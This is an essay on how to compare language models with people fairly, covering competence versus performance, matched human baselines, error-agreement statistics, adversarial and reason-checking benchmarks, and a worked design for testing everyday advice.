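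### When failure doesn't mean inability

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that people who compare humans with machines should separate what a system can do (competence) from what it does on one occasion (performance), as psychologists already do with infants and animals.

Babies drop their toys, which could mean that they don't understand gravity or only that they have poor control of their hands. To test their understanding without relying on their hands, psychologists showed them puppet shows. The babies looked longer at objects that floated in mid-air than at objects resting on a surface, which suggests that they expected unsupported objects to fall. The same approach can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers raised one named Nim among people and taught him sign language. He learned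 some words and short phrases but never the grammar, so his vocal tract wasn't the only obstacle.

When comparing people and machines, Firestone recommends giving both the same limitations where possible and otherwise adapting the task to each. For example, image-recognition programs that had to choose from a fixed list of labels labelled a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle". This seemed bizarre, but when people had to choose from a few of the same labels, they picked the program's answer more often than chance would predict.

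*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) extends the argument to language models and describes three kinds of obstacle that can make a capable model fail.

The first is an extra demand in the task. To test whether a model has learned that "every child has studied" is better English than "every child have studied", a researcher can ask it to reply "1" or "2" to say which sentence is better, or check which sentence it assigns a higher probability to. The second method often gives better results because the model can show that it follows the grammar without also having to judge it.

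The second obstacle is too little computation. The experimental model Huginn-0125 can repeat its internal processing as many times as the researcher chooses. In one WinoGrande sentence, somebody making lamps from glow sticks in mason jars needed larger jars because something was too big. With few repetitions the model answered that the jars were too big, and with more it switched to the correct answer, the glow sticks. A switch on one two-choice question could be luck, but it illustrates how a model can give a wrong answer because of the conditions of the test.

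The third is interference. A network may have learned a general method, but something it learned earlier, such as a set of memorised answers, still overrides it.

These obstacles can distort comparisons between models and people. In one study, people handled sentences with clauses nested inside clauses better than language models did, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. Millière and Rathkopf report that when another researcher put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

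This reasoning risks excusing any failure. Models can solve puzzles such as "if ABC changes to ABE, what does MNO change to?" (MNQ), but they did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Some researchers concluded that models lack a general ability to draw analogies. Others replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting positions, which the models did badly without a tool. People also have to count positions, but they seem to have less trouble with it.

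Researchers should accept such an excuse only if the model succeeds once they remove the suspected obstacle without giving away the answer. If a model solves the shuffled puzzles once it has a tool for counting, counting was the problem. If it still fails, as Nim did with sign language, the case that it lacks the ability is stronger.

### Moses, the bat and the ball

People fail easy questions too. If you ask how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. In another well-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents. But the bat would then cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20, so the ball must cost 5 cents.

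Nobody concludes that these people don't know the story of Noah or can't add, and for good reason. The same people would correctly answer a direct question about who built the ark, and most accept the correction as soon as they hear it. The mistake also depends on the question naming someone similar to Noah, since few people would answer "two" if it named Richard Nixon.

Some models' failures deserve the same leniency. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, could solve the car wash question but usually failed when the prompt contained a lot of unrelated text. DeepSeek-R1 consistently misused concepts, which is harder to excuse.

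Critics don't always hold models and people to the same standard. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes how they tend to demand nearly perfect scores from models on grammar tests while dismissing people's mistakes as slips. It suggests that researchers could discount some of the models' errors too, or count people's errors under matched conditions. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* likewise argues that critics examine the machine's score closely but rarely ask how the human comparison was chosen and scored. This bias is called "anthropofabulation", which means measuring other systems against an exaggerated idea of what people can do.

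It can be fair, however, to treat the same error differently in a person and a model. Someone who falls for the Moses illusion has probably shown thousands of times that they understand questions, so one mistake hardly changes our estimate of them. A newly released model has a shorter record, so the same mistake should change our estimate of it more. But that is a reason to collect more evidence about the model, not to score the two by different rules.

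### Which errors, and not just how many

Critics can accept all this and still object that models make the wrong kind of errors. People who miss the bat-and-ball problem nearly all make the same understandable mistake of answering 10 cents. A model might miss it only when the objects are changed to a racket and a shuttlecock, which would suggest that its answer depends on irrelevant details.

Researchers can measure whether two test-takers fail the same questions. Suppose a model and a person each get 90% right. If their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the questions. A common measure of agreement beyond chance is

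κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the model and the person agree on 94% of the questions, κ is 0.67, and seven in ten of the model's errors are on questions the person also missed. If they agree on 82%, κ is zero. Their scores are the same in both cases, but in the second, different things make questions hard for the model and for the person.

*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses this sort of comparison to distinguish human-level systems, which score as well as people, from human-like systems, which also have similar doubts, disagreements and errors. To test whether a system is human-like, researchers need to know how people answer, but many benchmarks give only an official answer.

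In one study, 117 people each answered a share of 270 questions, 30 from each of nine benchmarks. On average, they agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether a remark is supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, which is below chance. They gave one remark from that test, "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art," an average of 69 out of 100 for supportiveness, but its official label is "unsupportive".

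This figure doesn't carry over to questions about trophies and suitcases, because Ying and colleagues chose subjective topics such as humour and morality and had participants move sliders instead of choosing an answer. But on tests like theirs, a model that scored 95% would match the answer key far better than people do, and calling that "superhuman understanding" would be odd.

Millière and Rathkopf think that unhumanlike errors don't necessarily show that a model lacks understanding. A machine that uses a different method from ours can still add, provided the method works for new numbers. They call the opposite assumption "mechanistic chauvinism". Their view seems right, but the critics' point is still valuable. An odd error may reveal that a method doesn't generalise, and that matters whether or not a person would make the same error. If a model's advice about the car wash changes with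 the distance, that is evidence against understanding even if some people make the same mistake.

### Harder questions are not always better questions

When models began to saturate the benchmarks, many researchers responded by collecting questions that a chosen model got wrong. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, agree that the old benchmarks were broken but think this remedy hides the abilities that a test should measure. It exaggerates models' failures and removes questions that test the chosen model's strengths, even if the ability being measured depends on those strengths. It also rewards models for making different errors, even if they don't make fewer. A developer could rise on the leaderboard by avoiding the chosen model's training data, so that its own model fails on different questions.

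Human-and-model-in-the-loop collection is a common version of the method. In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), which introduced ANLI, paid writers produced entailment items that fooled a model but that another person would get right. Writers without special training were very inventive at this. Other people then had to check the items, since a model can also miss an item because the item itself is wrong. Tedeschi and colleagues add that the writers may concentrate on a few weaknesses of one model and fill the test with rare cases.

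Bowman and Dahl suggest using such attacks to measure how hard it is to find valid questions that fool each of several models, rather than making a leaderboard from the questions that worked. That would directly test whether failures are getting rarer.

They also set out what an ordinary benchmark needs: questions that cover the whole task, reliable answers, enough questions to detect real differences, and no reward for social prejudice. Reliable answers can be hard to get. Most Americans would say that "Ed ate a burrito" does not imply "Ed ate a sandwich", but some regulators have said it does. In one study they cite, about 20% of the items in several entailment datasets were significantly ambiguous.

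As models improve, tests need more questions to detect further progress. A few thousand are enough to detect a rise from 80% to 81%. A rise from 98% to 98.1% removes the same proportion of the errors, but detecting it takes about a hundred times as many questions. Bowman and Dahl estimate that 500,000 simple questions with ten annotations each would cost over $1 million.

### Checking the reasons as well as the answer

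Another approach is to keep the questions simple but require more than the answer. *Tiered Reasoning for Intuitive Physics* (Storks, Gao and colleagues, 2021) introduced a test called TRIP, built from pairs of short stories. In one pair, both stories have Ann sit down, unplug the telephone, pick up a pencil and open a book. She then writes in the book in one story and hears the telephone ring in the other.

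The system must first choose the plausible story, then identify the two sentences that conflict, here the unplugging and the ringing. Finally, it must state the physical facts behind the conflict, namely that the telephone lost power and needs power to ring. Accuracy requires only the first step, consistency the first two, and verifiability all three. Each score can therefore be no higher than the one before it, and a system that chooses for sound reasons should score similarly on all three.

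The systems that Storks and colleagues built from BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa chose the right story up to 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But they gave fully correct support for their choice at most 11% of the time. *From Heuristic to Analytic* (2023) treats such a gap as a sign of incoherent reasoning, because the system gets the right answer without valid support.

That is the most likely explanation for most of the gap, but the strict format probably adds to it. A system had to describe the facts using the researchers' own list of 20 physical attributes. A person who said "but she unplugged it" would show that they understood the story but wouldn't meet this requirement. Modern chatbots can explain themselves in ordinary words, which removes that obstacle, but the explanation a model writes may not describe how it got the answer. Grading the reasons would still have caught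 Perplexity's Sonar, which told people to drive to the car wash because walking burns calories.

### Longer tasks with a human comparison

In their detective game, Leelawat and Griffin tested models and people on long cases without answer options, and they checked their automatic grader against human assessors. About half of the models' improvement during 2025 was steady from one release to the next, and the rest was a jump when models that reason before answering arrived. That pattern would be hard to see on a multiple-choice test where the models already scored near the maximum. But a detective story tests many abilities at once, so a wrong solution doesn't show which one failed.

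Each design therefore protects against some mistakes and leaves others open.

| Design | What a high score would show | Why a low score might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Marking the reasons (TRIP) | The system can support its answer as well as pick it | It may fail only at the required way of explaining |
| Questions written to fool a model (ANLI) | The system resists known weaknesses | The questions may be rare or unfair to the chosen model |
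| New questions kept private | The system didn't memorise the answers | The questions or the key may be faulty, and outsiders can't check |
| Long natural tasks with human players (*Watson & Holmes*) | The system can combine abilities at a known human level | Any one of many abilities may have failed |

The designs are compatible, so a good test could combine most of them.

### A worked example: testing everyday advice

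Suppose researchers want to test the claim that a model gives workable advice at least as often as a typical adult when someone describes an everyday situation in English and asks what to do. The claim covers objects, people, time and cause, but not pictures, expert knowledge or matters of taste.

The researchers should take the situations from ordinary life and choose them before anyone sees a model's answers. Bowman and Dahl warn that the questions people ask a product reflect what they think it can do. People also rarely ask about things they find obvious. So instead of using questions typed into chatbots, the researchers could pay several hundred adults to write down the small practical decisions they make in one day, such as whether to take the car or when to put dinner in the oven. They would then draw 400 situations at random, replacing only those that fall outside the claim. If too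 few contain an unstated condition, like the car that has to be at the car wash, they could add more of that kind and give the added ones less weight in the total.

Each situation would have four versions: the original, a rewording, a version with a small change that calls for different advice, and a rewording of the changed version. That makes 1,600 questions. A separate panel would list every workable answer to each question, so that reasonable disagreement doesn't count as error. The researchers would keep the questions private and draw new situations every year, because running a test through a company's service reveals the questions to that company.

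For the human group, the researchers would recruit 400 adults who match the English-speaking population of one country in age and education. Each person would answer 40 questions and never see two versions of the same situation, which gives ten answers per question. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that people, unlike software, get tired, so sessions should be short. A quarter of the people would repeat their questions a month later, to show how consistent individuals are. At a minute per answer and $20 an hour, participants' pay would come to about $6,700. Collecting the situations and grading the answers would probably cost more.

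People and models would get the same instructions and practice examples, and both would write a sentence of advice and a sentence giving the reason. Graders who don't know which answers came from people would mark the advice and the reason separately. Each model would answer every question ten times under each of three conditions, always in a new conversation. The three conditions would be ordinary use, a long and irrelevant set of instructions before the question, and as much time to reason as the model needs. The results from ordinary use would measure the model's performance, and the differences between the three conditions would help to show what limits it.

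The main analysis would take the difference between the model's and people's success rates in each situation and average it over all 400 situations. If *s* is the standard deviation of those differences, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × *s*/√400. With *s* at 25 percentage points, the margin is about 2.5 points, so the test could detect a gap of three points. The calculation uses the 400 situations rather than their 1,600 versions because a system that misunderstands a situation will often fail several versions of it. The researchers would also report how many people the model outscores on the 40 questions each person answered, how often it gets all four versions of a situation right, and whether it fails where people fail.

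They should decide in advance how to interpret the likely results.

| Result | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| As good as people on the originals, much worse on the changed versions | The model gives the usual advice without taking the details into account |
| Worse than people in ordinary use, as good when it can reason at length | The model has the ability but doesn't always apply it |
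| Good advice, poor reasons | The score may overstate the ability, and researchers should look inside the model if they can |
| As good as people on all versions, with good reasons and consistent answers | The claim is probably true for situations like these |
| Model and people both fail the same changed versions | The change is probably a trick, or the answer key is wrong |
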